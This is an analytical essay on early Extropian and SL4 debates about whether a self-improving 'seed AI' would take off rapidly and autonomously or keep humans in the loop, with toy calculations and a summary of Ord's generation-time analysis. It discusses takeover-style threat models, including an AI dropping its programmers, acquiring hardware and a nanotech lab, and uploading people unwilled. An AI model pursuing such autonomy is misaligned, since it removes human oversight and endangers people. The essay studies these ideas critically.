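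Hanson did not get the analysis of timing he had hoped for. In a message that began "O.K. Uncle", he concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come with superhumans. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast they would come, but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them. This seems a fair description of the September messages, in which Vinge sorted takeoffs by speed but did not calculate any. By 17 September, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth.

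### One stage or two

Yudkowsky made his most direct statement about people in the loop in reply to a remark by Finney about Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Finney had noticed that the novel's Singularity seems to come from technology that joins people into a group mind, with no advanced AI involved. Yudkowsky agreed that most of Vinge's earlier stories were about enhanced people, but he called enhancement a "Slow Horizon" with a relatively long takeoff. Enhancement is a "two-stage cycle" in which intelligence improves technology, which then improves intelligence. A pure AI needs only one step, because it improves itself. He thought the slower cycle was great for stories, since a writer who includes a pure AI has to invent some barrier between it and the human characters.

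In practice, he expected the Singularity to come from AI, because the surgical enhancements he had written about needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. A few enhanced specialists might write the last lines of code, but they would not themselves be the Singularity.

Only one of his two arguments is about time. If each generation of designers has to grow up before it can improve the next, each round takes about twenty years, and a takeoff by that route would be slow. But this argument depends on operating on infants, so it doesn't apply to Clemmensen's collaboration or to the workstations and displays that Vinge wanted, where people can use a new tool the day they install it.

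Yudkowsky had made the other argument, about structure, four days earlier. In his notation, evolution shaping people is "A" being optimised by "B". If people took control of their own genetics, it would be "A" optimised by "B" optimised by "A". A seed AI, his term for a program built to understand and improve its own design, is "C" optimised by "C", and he thought it would follow a vastly different course.

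In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave the reasoning behind this. He described an AI by its raw computing power, its intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. In the short term, power is roughly fixed because better hardware takes months to arrive. But a more intelligent program can optimise its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent.

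A simplified version with a single number, which he did not use himself, shows the idea. Suppose that an improvement adds one unit of intelligence, and that every unit gained allows a further improvement worth k units. The total gain is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. If k is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), so the program gains 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 units when k is 0.9, and then it stops. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the case where improvement stops a bottleneck, and the point where improvements become self-sustaining the "Transcend Point". He thought that progress is either easy or very hard, so an AI would advance in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks.

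He wrote that slow improvement would occur only "due to human intervention or added power". People would help the machine when it got stuck. He expected a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before the breakthrough, so his own scenario contained a semiautomatic stage, though he didn't count it as part of the snap.

This argument leaves out time. The value of k determines whether improvements keep coming, but each one could take a second or a year. Yudkowsky partly recognised this when he allowed that an AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap in slow motion. A two-stage cycle can also have k greater than 1 and sustain itself, if a gain in human intelligence leads to technology that produces an even larger gain. The extra stage is a real disadvantage because it can add delays or lose some of the gains, but a cycle with two one-hour stages is still much faster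 than a cycle with a single stage of a month.

Yudkowsky wrote on 11 September that his description of a seed AI and the conclusions he drew from it would be "totally irrelevant" if the Singularity came about through neurological enhancement.

### Cultures, small insights and growth rates

Yudkowsky had been answering Max More, who accepted that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would immediately become drastically superintelligent. Hanson took More's side on 8 September. He wrote that people had been improving themselves for a very long time, and that the record suggested three things. First, smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they have already used up the easy ones. Second, growth is social, since the whole world economy improves together. Third, growth comes mainly from many small improvements, because large, easy ones are rare. He asked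 why an isolated AI should find a long run of large, easy improvements when nothing similar had done so.

Two days later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered the argument about A, B and C. Cultures can change themselves by deciding what adults teach the young, and he called them "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". If he was right, human cultures were already a case of "C" optimised by "C".

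Yudkowsky replied the same day that evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had produced culture and larger populations, but at no point had smartness increased smartness. This answered Hanson only in part. Schools and writing do leave the brain's basic wiring unchanged, and a program could change its equivalent of that wiring. But Hanson counted knowledge and social organisation as part of intelligence, and by that measure people had been using intelligence to increase intelligence for thousands of years. Yudkowsky needed to show that redesigning a mind yields much larger gains than teaching it more. One of his reasons to expect this was that an AI might have a sense for code comparable to the human sense for shapes, and so perceive what a program does without having to work it out. Neither he nor anyone else had measurements of these gains.

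They also disagreed about where progress in AI comes from. Yudkowsky had described its history as a handful of big successes in a wasteland of failures. Hanson answered that, if so, someone could fit the successes on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. He argued that since this is plainly false, most of the skill must consist of little insights that take years to collect.

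One of the successes on Yudkowsky's list was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb, including themselves. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from it. Lenat thought that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge, which he was trying to do in his next project, CYC.

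Yudkowsky summed up five AI systems in a sentence each. He added that the essential insight of general relativity fits into two sentences, but that they take years to understand. He said Lenat was wrong, because CYC had failed at all its major goals. He also quoted a news item about the biologist H. Allen Orr, who had argued that adaptation takes a few major mutations and many more minor ones.

The relativity example answers the one-page test, because a short statement of an insight needn't pass on the ability to use it, but it doesn't answer the point behind the test. Yudkowsky conceded that the big insight sits inside a structure of many small ones, and Orr's finding fits Hanson's view about as well as Yudkowsky's. The failure of CYC shows that one way of collecting small pieces of knowledge did not work, but not that an AI can do without them. If good design depends on thousands of minor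 lessons from experience, a young AI has to either gain that experience itself or keep asking people who have it, which would keep humans in the loop.

Hanson's last point in that message was that the history of human intelligence shows breakthroughs sharply changing growth rates, but not levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. He concluded that history gave some reason to expect faster growth in future, but very little to expect "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky said he didn't see what this had to do with anything, and repeated that the causes were different.

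He would have done better to reply that a large enough change in the growth rate looks like a change in level to anyone living through it. The world economy doubles in roughly twenty years. If it began to double every two weeks, only its growth rate would have jumped, but after twenty weeks it would be about a thousand times larger. Hanson's distinction rules out very little unless the growth rate also has a ceiling, and he did not propose one.

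### A disagreement about evidence

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed, more fundamentally, about what counts as evidence. Hanson listed ten processes, including the evolution of the biosphere and advances in computer hardware, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky answered that "the actual event will not be driven by analogies" but by facts of cognitive science and engineering. He had already written that people could debate either the dynamics of a specific AI or "battling analogies", and that nobody could settle the second kind of debate. Hanson thought that debating the specific AI rested on unusual assumptions, and was so opaque that people spent their time trying to work out what Yudkowsky meant.

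On 18 September Hanson asked Yudkowsky to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". He also asked why he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth if so many experts believed in it. Yudkowsky replied that he had defined the terms in earlier messages. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. This estimate rested on his confidence in his own design.

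Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson had also invited, wrote that if Yudkowsky had understood the request, he would have done more than tell people what his analysis didn't consist of. The criticism seems fair, and the request for an analysis of timing went unanswered.

But Hanson's case has a gap too. In nearly all his examples, including economic growth, science and the computer industry, people did part of the work in every round. The examples are good evidence that such processes grow steadily, but much weaker evidence about the process Yudkowsky was describing, which continued without people.

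### Chips that design chips

The closest thing to a coherent argument that Hanson could find was a passage in an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. Computer speeds double about every two years. If the researchers who achieve this are themselves computers, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on. Including the first two years, the doublings take four years in total, after which the speed would in theory be infinite.

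Hanson objected, much as he had to Clemmensen, that computer research had grown without shortening the doubling time in proportion. (The comparison is a little unfair, because doubling the number of researchers adds coordination and duplicated work that doubling their thinking speed would not.) Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario.

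Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the existing rate of progress came from "constant, unenhanced minds". Chip designers already used software to lay out circuits and simulate them before manufacture. An engineer uses chip C0 to design the faster C1, which then helps with C2. Sullivan doubted that people could build the chips of 1998 in two years, or possibly at all, without earlier chips. In his rough model, an unaided brain thinks up possibilities, evaluates them and remembers them. Paper took over much of the remembering, and computers were taking over the evaluation, which left people free to come up with ideas. He wrote that the next step was obvious, but he didn't see why it would be explosive rather than exponential.

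### How much time a person costs

A simple calculation helps with Sullivan's question. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not a forecast. Suppose that each round needs a fixed amount of human time, h, followed by some machine time. The machine time is m in the first round and shrinks by a factor s in each later one. The first n rounds then take

nh + m(1 − s⁻ⁿ)/(1 − 1/s)

where the first term is the human time and the second is the sum of m, m/s, m/s² and so on.

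Let h be one week, m four weeks and s two, so that the machine's part takes half as long each round. The first ten rounds take about 18 weeks. Without the human part they would take about 8, so it slightly more than doubles the total. The next ten rounds take about 10 weeks with the human part and 1.3 hours without it.

| Round | Machine time in that round | Total so far, with people | Total so far, without people |
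|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 42 hours | 12.75 weeks | 7.75 weeks |
| 10 | 1.3 hours | 18 weeks | just under 8 weeks |
| 20 | 4.6 seconds | 28 weeks | just under 8 weeks |

People's work takes up a fifth of the time in the first round, half in the third and more than 99 percent in the tenth. After that, making the machine faster saves almost no time. This is an example of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that nobody speeds up eventually limits the speed of the whole. The machine's own work never totals more than 8 weeks, however many rounds there are, which is the pattern of Yudkowsky's four years. But people add another week every round, so the combined total keeps growing.

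So a person does slow the process, eventually by an enormous factor, but one round a week is slow only compared with a machine that needs a few seconds. If each round doubles the system's ability, it is about a thousand times more able after 18 weeks and about a million times after 28. Doubling every week is roughly a hundred times faster than Hanson's guess of an economy that doubles every two years. The gain per round might also increase, because by the tenth round the machine is idle for almost the whole week while people deliberate, and it could use that time to test more alternatives for them to choose from.

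The human time, h, may also shrink, either because machines prepare the decisions better or because people check less. If h halves in every round too, any number of rounds fits into 10 weeks, and the process is nearly as fast as it would be without people. But the person then has about one second for the twentieth decision, which is too short to judge a new design. If h falls by only a tenth each round, the total still never exceeds 18 weeks. The person has most of a day for the twentieth decision, but only 18 seconds for the hundredth. In both cases the human contribution eventually becomes a formality, and the takeoff is then effectively autonomous.

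A person who really contributes therefore needs some minimum time, and in the long run this minimum matters more than the time needed at the start. If reading a summary and approving the next step takes an hour, the process settles at 168 rounds a week, with people working in shifts around the clock. That would still be a semiautomatic takeoff, but an extremely hard one.

Two of the assumptions favour the fully automatic process. One is that the machine's part of the work can keep getting shorter. If machine time never falls below a week, perhaps because each round includes a physical test, then rounds 11 to 20 take 10 weeks without people and 20 weeks with them, so including a person only doubles the time.

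The other is that the human work can be removed without adding time elsewhere. In practice a machine would have to do that work, and an early machine might be bad at it. Suppose it needs 10 weeks for what a person does in one, and that this time also halves with each round. Then the first ten rounds take 28 weeks without people, compared with 18 with them, and the purely automatic process doesn't catch up until about the twentieth round. The fastest approach is to keep the people for the first four rounds and drop them at the fifth, when the machine becomes faster at their job than they are. Yudkowsky's long period of fiddling with the code fits the early part of this pattern quite well, when having people in the loop speeds up the process.

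### Ord's analysis of the round time

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the general mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 28 August 2026. He calls the time for one pass around the loop the "generation time". His analysis ranges from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it.

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), in which the rate of progress depends on current capability, A. Yudkowsky wrote the same equation in 1998 as y′ = P(y), but said he would bet all his possessions that a real AI would not follow it. Economists prefer the version in which f(A) = kAʳ. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. The equation has no term for generation time because it treats every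 gain as feeding back instantly.

Ord replaces the smooth curve with steps. In each round A increases by f(A), and round n takes a time Tₙ. He proves that A can reach infinity at a finite date only if it grows without bound and the sum of all the times Tₙ is finite. If Tₙ is 1/2ⁿ, infinitely many rounds fit into one unit of time. If Tₙ is 1/n, the rounds keep getting shorter but their sum has no limit, so A can't reach infinity at a finite date however large the gains are. When the times shrink just slightly faster than 1/n, even small, diminishing gains are enough, as long as A still grows without bound.

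A fixed or minimum human time fails the condition on Tₙ, so a takeoff that needs people in every round can't reach infinity at a finite date, but this implies very little else. In Ord's example, each round adds A² to A, so starting from 1, the values after the first five rounds are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With the times from the illustration above, that takes under 13 weeks, including a week of human work in every round. This growth is much faster than exponential, although every value is finite. Sullivan had asked whether the next step would be explosive or merely exponential, but there is a large region between the two. Ord argues that once the model accounts for the separate steps, this region is the default for anything faster than exponential.

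He also thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, even without people. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the main training process for a model takes months. Improving the software around a finished model may take only seconds, but the gains from that alone would soon run out. He finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, steepen while AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off. If each round still needed a person, the faster exponential would run at the speed of the person or the machine, whichever was slower.

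Ord points out that none of this makes such a process safe. Even if AI only made everything ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord's results also imply that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude infinite growth without strong assumptions about what comes later, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the gains and the generation times. This limit applies to both Hanson's argument against a runaway, which relied on a long record of steady growth, and Yudkowsky's argument for one, which relied on breakthroughs. An observer can, however, measure how long a round takes, and how much of that time people need, as it happens.

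## Yudkowsky's seed AI: human programmers at the start, then none

In the September 1998 debate, Yudkowsky defended the idea of an AI that improves itself directly, rather than the slower cycle in which people improve technology and technology improves people. He said much less about how anyone would get such an AI started. On 28 April 1999, he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the full path. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) divides that path into fourteen steps, and people do much of the work in nearly all of them.

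Yudkowsky was proposing a plan for changing the future, not making a forecast. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity first. He worked backwards from the finished AI and concluded that writing it would take more brilliant programming than any single project could pay for. He therefore proposed starting an industry in which programmers everywhere would use an open-source AI to write and debug ordinary business software. They would use it because it saved them money, and their improvements would bring it closer to a seed AI. Clemmensen had relied on the same motive when he argued that people would build his system one useful part at a time.

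### From programming tool to seed AI

The plan has two software projects, Flare and Aicore. Flare is a programming language in which anyone can attach notes to any part of a program, such as an explanation of what that part is for. Aicore is the AI itself. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware".

In the first version of Aicore, people write nearly everything. For each subject, such as chess or cash flow, a programmer writes a module that can represent the subject and detect simple facts about it, then links it by hand to general modules for goals and causes. The program can then make plans and predictions about that subject. It can also improve some of its own rules of thumb, about as well as Lenat's EURISKO could, but it can't change its architecture or learn a new subject unaided.

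Later, copies of the AI on computers around the world exchange the rules of thumb they have found. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to cause a takeoff, because no copy would be more intelligent than its own computer allowed. He worried that the copies would find all the easy improvements in the first two days and then nothing interesting would happen. Hanson had made much the same objection to self-improvement in general.

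The program first makes a large improvement to its own speed. After a few years, volunteers have written so many modules for analysing programs that the AI can translate any programming language into machine code and back. It can then read and optimise its own code at every level. Yudkowsky credited this idea, the "self-optimizing compiler", to Clemmensen. Clemmensen's graduate student had optimised his own software in a night, whereas in Yudkowsky's version the work takes a community of programmers several years.

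The next major version of Aicore links its own modules together, though people may still have to label the functions inside them. It also improves the parts of its code that people have documented in a form it can use. Yudkowsky expected a superbly optimised program with some new tricks, but not a new kind of design. He thought it would still lack a spark of creativity, which people would have to add.

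In the final project, which Yudkowsky called Elisson, a team explains every aspect of the AI to the AI, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the architecture, and gives it the goal of thinking better. He expected this to be the deepest research project humanity would ever face. People's work is therefore hardest just before it ends, rather than tapering off as the AI improves.

### When the programmers stop

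Yudkowsky's plan left the team to judge when the AI could go on without them, and he proposed no test for deciding this. In the plan, Elisson rewrites itself with much greater creativity, shows flashes of intelligence, and then reaches the limits of its hardware. If the team believes that it could "go all the way", they quietly rent the best computer they can find for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If the attempt fails, they return to their research and try again when a much better computer becomes available, so they might misjudge the AI's readiness several times.

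In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI has to be intelligent enough both to take over the leadership of the project and to develop nanotechnology. He thought it very probable that it would reach both levels at almost the same time. He wanted people to have a laboratory ready in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins, because the AI might attract attention by renting one. He guessed that full nanotechnology would then take a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, but said he was no expert and could be completely wrong. Like the machine-tool workers in Clemmensen's scenario, the people who equip the laboratory are needed for a while but don't decide anything.

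Yudkowsky's timetable is lopsided. He allowed about four years to win a substantial number of users and six more for everything else, and two weeks is less than half a percent of those ten years.

Yudkowsky expected a rapid finish because, as he had argued in 1998, an AI's gains in efficiency feed back into its intelligence. He added that Cro-Magnons are better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability should rise sharply around the human level. The example is weak evidence that the finish would be rapid, because Cro-Magnons needed tens of thousands of years of accumulated culture before any of them could program.

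After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he wrote in a note added to the plan that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that a private team might now build the seed AI in three stages, without an industry behind it, and that the old plan would be a fallback. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a new design document. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, had announced that document to the Extropians with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

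The theory still left the programmers plenty to do. Yudkowsky (2001) listed their goals in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4 about the successor to that document. First they get the parts working separately. Then they make the parts produce a single "choreographed" thought, meaning that the machinery is real but the programmers have worked out every step in advance. To teach the AI about numbers, they write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then one for four, and eventually one for "number". Then they delete the symbol for three, put the AI in a simulated world where that symbol would be useful, and see whether it forms it again by itself.

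Yudkowsky grouped the work into three stages. First, people build a general intelligence, which changes its own code only in unintelligent ways. Next, the AI uses its intelligence to understand its design and rewrites itself in machine code. Finally, people raise its skills to human level, or give it more computing power, until the Singularity. By this stage, their work looks more like teaching than programming. He thought this stage might require more human input than the others but would probably go faster, because people could give the input at a very high level.

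In the same message he defined a hard takeoff as beginning when the AI starts up a curve of self-improvement that requires no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. An AI that merely rewrites its own code doesn't qualify. Vinge's hard takeoff was sudden, but Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention speed. It describes what this report calls an autonomous takeoff, and excludes a takeoff that needs people in every round of improvement, even if it takes only a month.

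The definition is clear, but nobody could apply it at the time, because someone watching an AI improve can't know that it won't stop. Yudkowsky partly acknowledged this when he said that, for safety, the programmers should assume a hard takeoff could begin in any stage, even the first. He guessed that it would come after the AI had begun to think in a broadly human way but well before it equaled a human.

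### Semiautomatic takeoff or ordinary software development?

Programmers have long used programs to improve other programs, and this is not usually called a takeoff. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed several types of self-improving software and defined the recursive type separately. In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that 80 percent of the human work on a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into making it self-improving, and 10 percent into making it "Friendly", his word for benevolent.

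In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished the two by dividing development into epochs according to how much of the improvement comes from the AI and how much from its programmers.

| Epoch | What the AI contributes | What the programmers contribute |
|---|---|---|
| First | Optimises code about as well as an ordinary compiler | All of the design |
| Second | Improves a few components, without noticeably speeding up the project | Nearly all of the improvement |
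| Third | Makes significant improvements and may take over a significant part of the work | Almost all of the creativity behind overall progress |
| Fourth | Makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers | The same kinds, but better ones, or more of them |

The first two epochs are ordinary software development, because the project would go almost as well without the AI's help. In the third and fourth, machines do much of the improving, but the project still depends on people. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore includes a semiautomatic phase. The list stops there, and he explained that AI researchers considered it taboo to discuss what comes next. He went on to say that the AI's contribution would equal and then exceed the programmers', and that at some point progress could continue without them.

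This phase may not be part of a takeoff, which starts at roughly human level. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a built-in sense for code might program better than people while it was still less intelligent than they were overall. If so, the programmers would drop out before the takeoff began, and the scenario would be a semiautomatic approach to an autonomous takeoff. But if the AI passed human level and still needed its programmers, the same methods would produce a semiautomatic takeoff. In the plan, he had also considered an AI that got stuck near human level. He thought this very unlikely, and wrote that if it happened, the team would have to grit their teeth, go public and hope for the best.

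In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky also named the distinction he had drawn against Hanson. He called human culture "weakly self-improving" and a seed AI "strongly self-improving", because only the AI's improvements change the thing that makes them. He inferred that the history of culture can't show how fast a seed AI would develop. He conceded that although its growth might eventually be faster than exponential, it might be slower than exponential at the start, when the intelligence doing the improving is still very weak. "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core," he wrote. The programmers therefore have to supply the intelligence until the core has enough of its own.

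A calculation suggests that the AI's rising share of the work would be a poor sign of when the phase will end. In the earlier illustration, where each improvement allows a further one k times as large, one unit of improvement grew to ten when k was 0.9. If people contributed the first unit, the AI did the other nine, or 90 percent of the total, but it still needs people to start it again. The same is true when k is 0.99 and the AI does 99 percent. It can continue without people only if k is 1 or more.

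The programmers could find out which case they were in by stopping their help and waiting. Near the threshold they would have to wait a long time, because ordinary variation could easily hide the difference. After ten rounds without help, an improvement would be about 10 percent smaller than the first if k were 0.99, and about 10 percent larger if k were 1.01. Yudkowsky compared the process to dominoes, where the arrangement determines how many fall. He wrote that people had no idea where open-ended improvement would begin, or how fast progress would be beyond that point.

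### The argument of August and September 1999

Yudkowsky was usually more sweeping on the Extropians list. In August 1999, Clint O'Dell asked what people meant by surviving the Singularity. Eugene Leitl, a frequent contributor, answered that humans might not survive, and that reaching the Singularity would mean going through great turmoil. Yudkowsky replied on 30 August that this was "untrue". Given a worldwide computer network, some open-source seed AI code, and a nanotechnology laboratory left online with poor security, he wrote, everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic". He added that this was at least the idea.

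This could only be true of the last step. A worldwide AI industry would have been growing for years beforehand, so people would have had plenty of time to panic. Yudkowsky evidently realised this, because he covered public opposition and possible bans in his plan and suggested that the programmers be ready to move to Australia or China. He also dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would attract too much public and government attention.

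The following day, Finney reminded him of Hanson's point that nobody knew how quickly it gets harder to increase intelligence as one becomes more intelligent. Going from an IQ of 400 to 800 might be easier than going from 200 to 400, or harder. Yudkowsky answered that he saw no reason why a computer with a million times the raw power of a brain shouldn't be at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. If difficulties came only after that, they would hardly matter. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks diminishing returns make superintelligence harmless, but Finney's question was about the earlier increases in intelligence. The computer in Yudkowsky's example was a nanocomputer, and in his plan the AI has to become superhuman before it can develop nanotechnology.

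Billy Brown, another subscriber, thought the outcome depended on how difficult AI and human enhancement turned out to be, in an argument that Leitl quoted at length on 1 September. If intelligence was extremely complex and depended on data structures that humans couldn't decipher, Brown argued, AI would advance slowly and enhanced humans would have a good chance of staying in charge. If programmers could build it with fairly comprehensible techniques, an AI could understand its own workings and would improve too fast for humanity to keep up. Brown considered the slow future somewhat more likely. He wrote that people's decisions had no effect on which future came, but he still hoped to be one of those doing the work, as insurance against the fast one.

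Brown was right that Yudkowsky's scenario depends on Elisson's programmers understanding the AI well enough to explain its design to it. If they can't, the AI has to work out its own design from scratch, and may need people's help with experiments for a long time.

Emlyn O'Regan wasn't convinced that progress would stay slow if AI turned out to be very hard. He argued that people would still have built the first AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, and since it would be more competent than its makers, it could presumably take their work further. He also thought that running the same mind perhaps a thousand times faster should amount to a leap in quality.

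The first part of O'Regan's argument moves too quickly from one person to a team. An AI that is slightly better than each of a thousand engineers isn't better than all of them together, and it may lack their experience or tools. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his fourth epoch, noting that programmers might stay ahead because there are many of them or because the AI runs slowly. The second part is stronger, because enough hardware to run the AI faster or copy it would remove the team's advantage in numbers. So the programmers' departure might depend as much on the price of computers as on the quality of the software.

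Leitl attacked the assumption that Brown and Yudkowsky shared. He wrote that AI coded by hand would "never become relevant", and that nobody has to understand the physics of a mind to produce one, since evolution produced minds without any understanding. He proposed setting up a good starting population of programs on massively parallel hardware and letting them evolve against each other at high speed. He expected this to be much easier than significantly enhancing humans, which he thought would require uploading them into computers. So an AI that nobody could decipher might still arrive early, and he called building one very dangerous.

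Human involvement ends sooner in Leitl's version than in Yudkowsky's. People supply the first population and the rules of the contest, and the later rounds run without them. But Leitl claimed that the starting conditions wouldn't affect the final result. If so, people couldn't influence the AI's goals by choosing those conditions. By 2002 Yudkowsky accepted that a process without deliberate thought could in theory bootstrap itself to intelligence. He found this disturbing because he couldn't think of a way to bring such a system within human morality.

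Leitl was closer to right about how people would build AI. Developers now train their most capable systems instead of writing them by hand, though usually not by evolution, and they only partly understand the results. This doesn't settle Brown's question of whether such an AI could improve itself quickly.

### "The last few minutes"

By 2002 some subscribers were describing only the end of the scenario. One, who posted as spike66, had discussed soft and hard takeoffs with others at Extro-5, the Extropians' 2001 conference. In April 2002 he summarised the hardest takeoff he knew of, which he believed Yudkowsky and others favoured. In his version, during the last few minutes before the Singularity, the AI writes all the necessary software without human guidance, then uploads every sentient creature into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He asked supporters of a hard takeoff whether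 this was about right.

Yudkowsky answered on 24 April that any superintelligence worthy of the name could upload people against their will, but that he knew of only one person, Michael Anissimov, who had talked about doing so. He considered it a violation of Friendliness and thought Anissimov might have changed his mind. He did not address the last few minutes.

This is little evidence that he agreed, since he was answering the part that made his project look monstrous. Three days earlier, in *PAPER*, Yudkowsky (2002) had announced a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* to the same list. In that paper, programmers dominate the early epochs. The two accounts are compatible, since an AI that works without human guidance in the last few minutes presumably had some before that. But a reader who knew only the summary would have no reason to think about the years of human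 work.

Later definitions mention that work even less. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines the term as a general AI that improves itself by rewriting its code "without human intervention". According to the entry, the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond over many iterations. People still create the starting conditions, but this process is close to the bootstrapping from an unintelligent core that Yudkowsky had said nobody could rely on.

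### The assumptions that Yudkowsky dropped

Yudkowsky's note shows that he dropped the open-source industry before any other major part of the published plan. In August 2001 he still considered Flare necessary, but only as a better programming tool.

Yudkowsky also became much more worried about what a seed AI would want. In November 1999 he told the Extropians that he had invented the term and was certainly not worried about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis, though the plan did already call for a safe system of goals in the later versions of Aicore. By June 2001 he had written a book-length work on the subject. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design that an AI would need in order to be benevolent, and treated the differences between its psychology and a human's as partly the designers' choice. Two months later he told SL4 that the programmers should finish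 this work before a hard takeoff starts, and that they have to do it early if they aren't sure when that will be.

Yudkowsky's later research concerned the same problem. He wrote on his website that he hoped to develop a formal theory of how minds that can modify themselves keep their goals. He gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill them. The Institute had meanwhile stopped trying to build a seed AI. In September 2021 an editor of the Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* page marked it as out of date because it still described the Institute's attempt.

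Yudkowsky also stopped wanting to rush AI development. In 1999 he had wanted as many programmers as possible to work on AI in public, so that it would arrive before nanotechnological weapons did. Years later, in the science journalist John Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined a well-paid "Manhattan Project on an island somewhere", where researchers could work on parts of the problem without each publication bringing the end of the world closer, though he saw roughly zero hope that it would happen.

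## The Extro-5 panel of 2001: augmented people, autonomous machines or a global network

Yudkowsky expected a machine to outgrow its programmers, but many Extropians hoped people would improve along with their machines. In March 2001 Max More asked the Extropians list for advice on choosing speakers for Extro-5, the Extropy Institute's fifth conference. In *EXTRO-5*, More (2001) gave the question for one session as "Can we keep up with AIs by integrating with technology?" He suggested more than a dozen speakers, including Vinge, Lenat and Kurzweil. Of the three people who eventually joined him on the panel, only Sandberg had been among his suggestions.

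The conference took place in San Jose from 15 to 17 June. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* gives the panel's title as "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence". The other two speakers were Peter Voss, who was trying to build a general AI, and Marc Stiegler, a software developer and science fiction writer. Voss had discussed whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly on a panel with Hanson and Minsky at the 1997 conference. The writer Amara Angelica published an account of the Extro-5 panel in July 2001.

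About 150 people attended, according to *Reason*'s magazine report *Live from Extro-5* (2001), which also explains what they meant by hard and soft takeoffs. In a hard takeoff, an independent computer improves itself exponentially and passes human intelligence within a very short time. In a soft takeoff, superhuman intelligence emerges over time from many systems that people built to enhance themselves, and when a general intelligence appears, it becomes part of those systems. Because these definitions combine speed with independence, a group of people and programs that became superhuman together in a month would fit neither.

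### Specialised machines and the cost of generality

Sandberg expected a soft takeoff. He thought people would surround themselves with many specialised systems, and that general intelligence would join these systems later. One of his reasons was that few researchers were working on general intelligence. He also thought specialised machines had an advantage over general ones, citing the bias–variance dilemma, a result from statistics.

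A learning program can make errors because its built-in assumptions don't fit the problem, which statisticians call bias, or because its conclusions depend too much on accidents in the data, which they call variance. A program with few assumptions has little bias, but it needs a lot of data to reduce the variance.

Suppose that two programs estimate a shop's average number of customers for each day of the week. The number on any one day varies by about 20 around that day's average. The specialised program assumes that all weekdays are alike and that Saturdays and Sundays are alike, so it has only two averages to learn. The general program makes no such assumptions and has to learn seven. If the assumptions are correct, the specialised program's estimates are typically off by about 11 customers after one week, and the general program's by 20. The general program needs three and a half weeks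 of data to match the specialised program's accuracy after one week.

Suppose the owner moves both programs to a shop that gets 170 customers on Mondays and 100 on every other day. The specialised program treats Monday like the other weekdays, so its typical error never falls below about 24, however much data it gets. The general program's error starts at 20 again and keeps falling.

When data is scarce, it is therefore more efficient to build a separate program for each job, provided the general program would start every job from nothing. If the general program has already trained on the records of a thousand shops, it can start with the assumption that weekends differ from weekdays, and drop it when a shop turns out to be unusual. It would then learn nearly as quickly as the specialised program in an ordinary shop and do much better in an unusual one. So the bias–variance dilemma favours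 specialised machines only until someone can train a general one on enough related problems.

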